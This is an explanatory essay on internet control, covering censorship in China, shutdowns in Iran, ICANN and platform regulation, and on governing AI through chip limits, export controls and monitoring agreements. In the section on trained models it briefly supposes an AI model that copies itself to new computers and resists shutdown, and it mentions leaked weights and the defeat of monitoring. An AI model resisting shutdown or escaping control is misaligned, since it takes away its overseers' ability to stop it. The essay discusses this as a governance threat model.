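The engineers who designed the internet kept the network simple. A computer splits a message into packets and writes an address on each one. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet on, without needing to know whether it contains an email or part of a film. Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained the reasoning in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). Only the computers at either end can be sure that a file has arrived intact. Since they have to check it anyway, there is often little point in making the network check it too.

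This design let anyone invent a new use for the network without asking permission. It also meant that a packet did not identify the person who sent it.

The programmer John Gilmore said in 1993 that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. In a 1996 declaration, the writer John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. President Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to a wall. This optimism had a technical basis, because routers do redirect traffic when a path fails. But they can do so only if another path exists, and in many countries all traffic from abroad passes through a few companies.

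### Code, intermediaries and devices

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software and hardware regulate behaviour much as laws do, and that people can redesign them. He compared the University of Chicago, where anyone could connect a computer to the network anonymously, with Harvard, which admitted only registered machines and could monitor what they did. Both networks used the same internet protocols, so the freedom at Chicago was its administrators' choice. Lessig expected businesses to add identification because they wanted to know their customers, and governments to encourage this by regulating the companies that write the code.

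In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that a state can threaten intermediaries on its own territory, such as internet providers, search engines and banks, so it rarely needs to find every user or reach a foreign website. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its visitors were, but experts advising the court estimated that it could identify about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary that the court could fine, and it removed the items a few months later.

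Most laws work well enough even if enforcement misses 30 per cent of users. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard worried about what would happen if governments could close such gaps. An ordinary personal computer runs whatever its owner installs. But if the maker of a phone or video recorder can update it remotely after selling it, a court or a ministry can order the maker to change it. Zittrain called the result "perfect enforcement". He pointed out that societies tolerate some bad laws because the police enforce them loosely, and that people would lose this protection if their devices enforced every rule automatically.

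Zittrain also understood that customers like these devices because they are safer and easier to use. His concern has turned out to be realistic. In November 2022, after protesters in China used Apple's AirDrop feature to pass leaflets from phone to phone, Apple updated iPhones sold there to accept files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time. Apple never said that the government had asked for this, and it later made the same change worldwide to reduce spam. Even so, one company had changed a tool that protesters depended on, and had done so on millions of phones at once.

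### How China controls its internet

China combines filters on the network with legal pressure on platforms and rules about identity. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, list the main techniques of the filtering system, known as the Great Firewall. They act at different points in a visit to a website:

- The browser first looks up the site's numerical address. The firewall can send back a false answer before the real one arrives.
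- If the browser already knows the address, the firewall can block all traffic to it.
- Many sites share an address. An encrypted connection usually begins by naming the site in readable text, and the firewall can break the connection when it sees a banned name.
- If the user connects through a proxy, a computer abroad that relays the traffic, the firewall looks for telltale patterns. It then contacts the suspected proxy itself to see how it responds.

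The firewall mainly keeps foreign services out. Chinese companies offer substitutes for most of them, and the government holds these companies responsible for what their users write. It can fine or close a site that fails to comply. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) reports that a single site might employ up to 1,000 censors.

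Identity rules discourage people from posting banned material. China already required users to register with their real names, and a national online identity system took effect on 15 July 2025. Six agencies issued the rules, which encourage people to obtain an official number and certificate for logging in to different services, according to MLex's *China's new measures for online-identity authentication to take effect July 15* (2025). Platforms may not store the real identity of anyone who logs in this way, which could protect users from careless or dishonest companies, but the system also gives the state more control. A critic in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025) warns that officials could erase a person's whole online existence by revoking one certificate, whereas someone banned from a platform could previously move to another.

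### What the censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts wanted to know what the Chinese government was trying to prevent. They wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could read them, and then checked repeatedly whether each post was still there. Censors removed about 13 per cent of posts overall.

The team chose 85 topics, looked for sudden bursts of discussion, and identified the event behind each of the 87 bursts they found. They then compared the share of posts that censors removed during bursts with the share removed at other times. On average, the share rose by 27 percentage points during bursts about events that might bring people together to act, such as protests. It fell by 1 point during bursts about government policies and by 4 points during those about other news.

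Many harsh criticisms of the government stayed online, but censors removed posts on both sides of an argument about a protest. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodine in salt protects against radiation sent crowds to the shops. Censors deleted that too, although it had nothing to do with the government.

That study could only observe posts that had already appeared, so the same researchers ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, each written by hand. They randomly assigned which accounts would support or criticise the government, and on which events. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether the post supported or criticised the government made no detectable difference.

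The researchers also set up a Chinese social media site, closed to the public, and asked the software company how to keep it legal. Its staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Two-thirds of the sites in the experiment automatically held some posts for review, but the keyword filters were poor at finding the posts the government cared about. People found most of those by reading, which AI can now do far more cheaply.

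The Chinese government also writes social media posts of its own. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) identifies 43,757 of them in leaked emails from one district's propaganda office and estimates that officials produce about 448 million a year nationwide. Most praise China or its revolutionary history, apparently to change the subject. The national total is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a single district.

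Some scholars disagree about the purpose of censorship. *Dilemma of criticism*, an article on Chinese media censorship, contrasts this account with the view that the party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. All three studies cover 2011 to 2014, and China has tightened its controls since then. King and colleagues couldn't measure how much people left unwritten out of fear of arrest.

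If they are right about those years, the government could safely let people complain because it could stop them from organising. Complaints even helped it find incompetent local officials. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, a society restrains its state through its ability to organise, so fairly lively public debate can coexist with very little accountability.

### Shutdowns

A government without an elaborate filtering system can still order internet providers to switch off the connection. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the campaign group Access Now and its partners, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Conflicts accounted for 125 and protests for 64. Some governments also cut connections during school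 exams to prevent cheating.

Counts of shutdowns depend on the method. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, recorded only 916 from 2019 to 2025. Almost 71 per cent of them lasted a day or less, according to its *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*. But Rosson and Anthonio's *Deliberately forgotten* (2026) counts 75 shutdowns that continued from 2025 into 2026 and reports that indefinite shutdowns increase every year.

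Internet shutdowns are much easier to detect than a hidden weapons programme. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes platforms that measure interference from outside, including one that covers more than 200 countries. This evidence is useful because governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025, but it has little effect on a government that doesn't mind getting caught.

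### Iran's 88 days offline

Prakash (2026) reports in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* that Iran's government cut an estimated 92 million people off from the internet on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. By 12 February, a rights group based in the United States had confirmed 7,002 killings in the crackdown. The shutdown made it much harder for Iranians to tell one another, or anyone abroad, what was happening.

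Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet again on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked. International access stayed at around 1 per cent of its pre-war level, according to SBS (2026), while a slow domestic network carried a few basic services and state-controlled news. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of shutdown and considers it the longest national shutdown in history, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026).

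Governments have a better excuse for shutting down the internet during a war than during protests, since an enemy can use open networks for spying or sabotage. But the blackout continued for 48 days after the ceasefire of 8 April.

Iran's communications minister put the direct cost of the blackout at $35.7 million a day, and independent economists estimate $70 million to $80 million with indirect losses, according to NIAC's *Iran's two wave internet blackout*. NetBlocks estimated direct losses over the 88 days at about $3.29 billion, according to Independent Persian, which is roughly $36 for every Iranian. The minister also said about 10 million people have jobs that depend on the internet. An Iranian programmer quoted in Al-Monitor's *Greetings after 88 days* (2026) said that people who had sold goods through Instagram or Telegram because they couldn't afford a shop "lost everything".

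These costs would restrain the government more if its supporters had to bear them. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes approved accounts that kept posting on X throughout the shutdown and presented themselves as the voice of the nation. Iranians call phone lines exempt from filtering "white SIM cards". The government reduces the damage the next shutdown will do to it by exempting the people it needs most.

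In the inequality R ≤ C ≤ T, Iran's control, C, is far above T, the most control that outsiders could hold to account. The officials people were protesting against decided who could communicate, and in January they did so while their forces were killing protesters. This is stronger evidence of too much governability than anything in the history of nuclear weapons, where the potential abusers of control have mostly been foreign governments with rivals.

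### Shared control of names and addresses

One part of the internet, the domain name system, needs central control to work. It translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use to find each other. A short master list at the top of the system, called the root zone, records who runs each ending, such as .org or .fr. If two countries used different lists, the same name could lead to different places.

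The computer scientist Jon Postel managed much of this system for years under American government contracts. In 1998 the job passed to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit in which engineers, companies, users and governments take part. The US Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and had to approve every change to the root zone. Other governments resented this American control, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

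In March 2014 the United States offered to give up its role overseeing the internet's domain name system, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. ICANN's participants spent more than two years designing new checks on the organisation, including a power to remove its directors and a process for independent review. Some Republicans warned that authoritarian states would take over, and four state attorneys general sued to stop the change. A judge refused to block it, and the US government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

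The United States gave up control of the root zone, the internet's list of top-level domains, much more easily than it could have given up the bomb in 1946. The root zone was a poor weapon. If Washington had deleted a hostile country from the list, other governments would have had good reason to set up their own, and the American list would have lost its value. The twelve organisations that run the servers publishing the list could also have refused to publish the change. ICANN operates under the same limits. When Ukraine asked it to disconnect Russian domains after Russia's 2022 invasion, it declined, saying that its role was to keep the internet working.

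### Why governments couldn't agree on content

Every government benefits from having one list of internet addresses and gains little by breaking the common rule. Neither is true of content, because a country can block a page at home without an international agreement, and a common rule would require some countries to give up principles they consider essential. Germany, for example, bans Nazi propaganda that the American constitution protects.

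The negotiators of the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention agreed to outlaw hacking, fraud and child abuse images, but the United States would not accept a ban on racist speech. They put that ban in a separate protocol, which the United States has never joined. Countries can therefore agree on content where nearly all of them already have the same law.

The UN General Assembly adopted the outcome of its latest ten-year review of internet governance by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The outcome gave a permanent mandate to the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners meet but cannot make binding decisions. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that members of the G77, a group of developing countries, complained that governments and companies in richer countries increasingly make the decisions that affect them. Negotiators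 discussed a separate track for governments within the forum and settled on a dialogue between governments that others can join.

Consensus was easier to reach because the forum has so little power. Developing countries' complaint is still reasonable, since ICANN's meetings favour people whose employers can pay them to attend. The next review is due in 2035.

### The same companies serve democracies and dictatorships

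The internet became easier to regulate as more of it moved onto a few platforms and cloud services. The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for misleading users about which accounts it had verified. Regulators could hardly have supervised the thousands of small forums that people used twenty years earlier.

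Like the EU, authoritarian governments use the method Goldsmith and Wu describe. Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app in which supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Navalny's supporters had no realistic appeal, whereas an elected parliament passed the EU's law and X can challenge its fine before independent judges.

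Cloud providers at first made censorship harder. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, the app moved between addresses belonging to Amazon and Google. The Russian regulator blocked millions of these addresses and disrupted many unrelated businesses, while Telegram mostly kept working. Some apps also used "domain fronting", which makes forbidden traffic appear to be going to a permitted site on the same cloud. A censor could stop it only by blocking the permitted site too. Google and Amazon ended the practice that spring, and dissidents lost the use of it.

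A state can control the internet even when many companies run it. King and colleagues found that Chinese social media was spread over hundreds of local sites, but the censors still succeeded because the state could punish any site that disobeyed. Russia had many internet providers, so a 2019 law required them to install filtering equipment that the regulator operates directly. Officials used this equipment to slow Twitter in 2021. A state with enough authority over its companies can create a chokepoint in a network that had none.

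### How much control is still incomplete?

Many people in China get past the firewall. Habib and colleagues identified 3,431 active "airports", underground services that sell access to proxies. Of 1,667 people they surveyed, 55 per cent used one, and those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month. The researchers recruited respondents through groups interested in avoiding censorship, so the survey doesn't measure how common this is in China as a whole.

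The airports are also a weaker form of resistance than their number suggests. They often accept payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which the government can monitor, and officials frequently close them down. Many also censor their customers. Of 15 that the researchers tested, 12 blocked sites linked to the banned Falun Gong movement and nine blocked foreign news outlets. A government can tolerate these services if most people don't use them, and it can tighten enforcement in a crisis. In Iran, many of the proxies people had relied on were no longer effective or affordable even after the blackout ended, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access* (2026).

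Courts have had some success in limiting internet shutdowns. In 2025 a West African regional court ruled that Senegal had acted unlawfully by shutting down the internet. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that indefinite shutdowns are illegal and that the government must publish its shutdown orders, but India still had 65 shutdowns in 2025. Judges usually rule after the connection has returned, so they are better at discouraging future shutdowns than at ending current ones. They do little in countries where the government controls the courts.

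Competition has mixed effects on censorship. In the Chinese experiment, private sites held back fewer posts for review than government sites did, probably because they wanted to attract users. But they still deleted what the state cared about most.

Satellite internet is a more serious challenge, because the traffic doesn't pass through the state's gateways. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, became widespread, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. In *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, Digital Impact Lab (2026) points out that this would also stop hospitals, banks and water pumps, and that terminals running on batteries might stay online anyway. It interprets the remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

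Governments are already responding by seizing or jamming the equipment. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. The operator can also cut off customers. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. That was probably a good use of the power, but Iranians who rely on the service would have little recourse if the company disconnected them.

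## Limiting AI training through control of chips

A company that wants to train a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. People can copy algorithms and trained models as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s, but chips are physical objects that few factories can make. Some governments and researchers therefore hope to restrain AI by controlling chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains bomb-making by controlling fissile material. The comparison is imperfect because the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs has changed little in decades.

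### Why chips are the proposed chokepoint

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which they count in operations (single arithmetic steps). *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an influential description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is detectable because it uses a lot of electricity and cooling. Suppliers can exclude a customer by refusing to sell it chips, and inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips.

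The supply chain is also narrow. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their smallest circuits. Most of the chips' total computing power ends up in a fairly small number of big data centres.

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, also uses 10²⁶. These rules require developers to report on or test their models, but they don't limit how much compute anyone may use.

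### Barnett's plan for a limit

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments would need if they ever decided to stop the most advanced AI development, and how they could lose the ability to do so. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, but his question also matters to people who don't want a halt today. The plan he considers has five main parts:

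- States ban training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody uses those chips for banned training or tampers with them.
- Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on making general-purpose AI more capable.

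Each country would apply these rules at home and let other countries check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett doesn't consider them "catastrophically dangerous". He uses that term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop one that could, or be modified to do either. A government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety techniques could use many of the same mechanisms.

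### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett identifies 15 "pathways" by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each pathway would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Someone finds ways to defeat the monitoring |
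| Weaker thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can operate without humans gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; war or a more divided world prevents cooperation | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody will enforce the rules |

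The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they follow a sensible pattern. Everything he calls almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or files that people can copy, such as a more efficient way to train a model. Most of what he calls reversible is political, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections, which it can change later.

The pathways also make one another worse. For example, a hidden stock of chips that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be large enough after a few years of better algorithms. Barnett thinks nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, so he advises governments to begin tracking chips and monitoring AI capabilities now.

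### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Suppose that reaching some fixed capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better algorithms divide this number by g every year. After t years, the same capability takes

10²⁶ / gᵗ operations.

The chip counts below are based on each chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. At that speed, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips.

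| g | Operations needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day run | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,070 | 25 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 130 | 15 months |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | Less than one | 7 months |

Whether a limit on training can last depends heavily on g. At g = 3, a developer would still need a cluster that inspectors might find. At g = 6, the chips would fit in a few racks of an ordinary server room, and at g = 60, a single chip could complete the training run in two weeks.

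Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with g = 6, that would cut the cost of the same capability by a factor of about 475 in three years.

### Why estimates of g differ so much

A widely used estimate from 2024 puts g at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Barnett cites figures from 3 to 60.

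Ho, Denain and colleagues' method shows where the uncertainty comes from. They combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then looked at families of Meta's Llama models that shared the same algorithms and data, to see how much the score rises with compute alone. On average it rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The leading models were also improving by 0.297 points a year for reasons other than compute, so

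g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The 0.168 is in an exponent, so a modest error in it changes the answer a great deal. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of about 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give about 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to discard it.

The value of g may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both helped large runs more than small ones. If later improvements follow the same pattern, developers with small clusters will benefit less than the table suggests. A cap on compute would also slow measured progress in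 algorithms, because some of that progress came from training at larger scales.

AI could push g in the other direction by doing more of the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this is already happening at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about what the evidence means.

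Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributes 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to AI. He argues that the true share is below half, because Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten while compute stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times faster. If compute also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times faster. On this model, governments could slow progress by limiting the compute available for research. But a ban on single runs above 10²⁶ operations wouldn't limit total research compute, since a company could still run thousands of smaller experiments.

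### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating large developers, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

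A commenter on the forum LessWrong called this very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Some plans assume that developers can safely publish better algorithms because governments will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner.

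Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶. That is a fair correction, and other companies might not be able to match Anthropic's efficiency. Even so, a ban starting at 10²⁶ would have allowed some of the year's best models.

Compute still matters to AI companies. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and related infrastructure, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That money pays for experiments and serving customers as well as the final training runs that count for legal purposes.

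### American chip controls

Unlike Barnett's plan, current US chip controls are meant to keep advanced computing from China, not to limit how much American companies train.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

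In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on chip sales to China. It began to review applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number that go to American users, and it requires buyers to screen customers who use the chips remotely.

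Officials then turned to chips outside China. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. On 31 May the government reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. The requirement dates from 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

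Companies can also rent chips over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to data centres worldwide that rent out large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, describes the rule as a way to stop companies from renting chips to get around limits on shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,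 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

At the speed assumed in the table, 760 H100s could perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the rule still allows a training run at the European threshold, but only a slow one.

The same rule formally removed the Biden administration's export control on model weights. The United States is therefore tightening its control of chips while dropping a control on the models trained on them.

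### Smuggling and open-weight models

In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite licence requirements, with a median of 140,000. That is almost five times the number used in a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, although smuggled chips go to many buyers and would be hard to assemble into one cluster. Barnett points out that smuggled chips leave few formal records, so they would be hard to find under a future agreement.

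Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to the leaders, and many publish their model weights for anyone to download. In late 2026 the best of all such "open-weight" models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest released models by some months. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, using different methods. The leading American companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap with the best existing models is larger.

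People draw opposite conclusions from this. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that export controls don't work. It also quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark, who replied that with "arbitrarily large amounts of compute" DeepSeek might become a closer competitor. Clark's claim is plausible, so a small gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect. But the gap matters more than its cause for preventing catastrophe. If a leading company discovers that its new model is dangerous, the world may have only months before anyone can download something similar, much less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

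### Why a trained model is harder to control

A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett therefore argues that governments should stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once such a model exists, governments would have to watch every cluster that could run it, including very small ones.

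Even if a state deleted every copy of the model it had, it might be unable to prove this to a rival, because training normally spreads copies of the weights over many chips and developers save earlier versions along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A trained model is harder to account for than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because it can be copied easily, as a gene can.

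If someone published the weights, thousands of people might download them within hours. A model that could copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and notes that even these might fail.

Chips would still offer some control after training. A few chips can run one copy of a model, but not the thousands of copies that a company might use to automate its research. Some models also perform better if they can reason for longer, which takes more compute. Governments might therefore limit what a dangerous model could do at scale by monitoring large clusters, although this would help little if one copy could do great harm.

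### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

A treaty on AI training would need inspections, which would bring back the trade-off between transparency and security. AI data centres are easy to find, like missile silos, but people use them for business, science and military work at the same time, and outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is doing.

Daley examines a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint office would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of the other's large training runs.

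He argues that better monitoring could make even this agreement harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made the general point that new technology can help monitors learn more about both compliance and other secrets. Software that detects a banned training run could also use routine records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A government must also consider what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

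Fear of spying would lead each side to share less. This would leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the treaty could use to demand closer inspections, as happened in the 1963 test-ban talks. Those demands would increase the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises the chance of catching a cheat with a given amount of access, but it also lowers the amount of access a state can safely allow. Daley shows that the second effect could be larger, but nobody has measured either.

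The best reply is to run experiments, as Daley himself recommends. Long before governments agreed to the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an international group of seismologists began two decades of tests on methods that later became part of its monitoring system. Chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists could likewise test AI monitoring now, at first through unofficial or separate national exercises. They would measure what each system detects and what it leaks beyond whether a state is complying. Researchers have already shown a way to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, though not against a determined state.

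Tests like these would give governments evidence against exaggerated objections, and they don't require a treaty first. But the nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging, because the test-ban treaty has still not come into force. Several countries, including the United States, haven't ratified it. AI negotiators would also have less time. Even at g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, so negotiators would have to keep revising what the monitors look for.

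Monitoring must also detect banned training runs while they are under way, because inspectors who discover a run after the developer has copied the finished model are too late to prevent it. Barnett describes a cruder fallback in which states switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would reveal little about how anyone uses the chips, but states would give up all the benefits of running them.

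None of this helps if one side doesn't want an agreement. Daley notes that a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival. The United States had a similar reason in 1946 to delay giving up its nuclear monopoly.

### The case against compute limits

The Cairo Review puts the cost of American chip controls to the semiconductor industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. It also counts the cost of China's retaliation, which included restrictions on rare earths that other industries need. It argues that the controls have blocked cooperation with China on AI safety and could make a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

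Most of this criticism concerns one country using chips against another, so it doesn't apply directly to limits that both accept. Barnett's early steps, such as keeping a record of where chips are, would cost far less. But the history of American controls makes it harder to persuade China to agree to a limit. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a treaty on compute was another attempt to hold their country back, just as several developing countries distrusted Western controls on biological equipment.

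Another objection is that a number such as 10²⁶ looks more precise than it is. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and it isn't always clear what to count. Caputo points out that the AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute used for" training, a phrase regulators would have to stretch to cover newer ways of improving a model's reasoning. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may also differ greatly in what they can do.

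Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour a compute limit but accept that any fixed number will soon be out of date. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, and lower it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. This is better than keeping the limit fixed, but the panel would learn that it was too high only after someone had trained the more efficient model. The researchers also want a substantial safety margin because capability tests are still imprecise, though a larger margin would catch more projects that are harmless.

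A limit on one method also encourages developers to use others, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers a question instead of training a bigger one. Caputo was right to warn that the size of a training run would become a poorer guide to capability, and he recommends that regulators also monitor data, new algorithms and the compute that models use after training. He was writing when many researchers thought that bigger training runs were reaching their limits, a forecast that looks premature because companies have since continued to buy far more compute.

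Governments could limit capability directly instead of limiting compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also much harder than compute to check from outside, since a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't measure a model's loss. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but it is one of the few measures that a rival government could verify.

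The most serious problem is that if g stays high, the limit will keep falling and governments will have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett accepts that the approach would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. Lowering g would mean restricting research, perhaps by keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. The consultants who designed the 1946 plan rejected a system based on inspection alone partly because it would have required keeping track of scientists in a similar way.

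Even the milder measures would shift power to cloud companies. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and offering these buyers cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres that inspectors can monitor. Universities and small companies could still use the chips, but only on terms set by the cloud companies, some of which develop leading AI models themselves.

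## Who controls the strongest AI models

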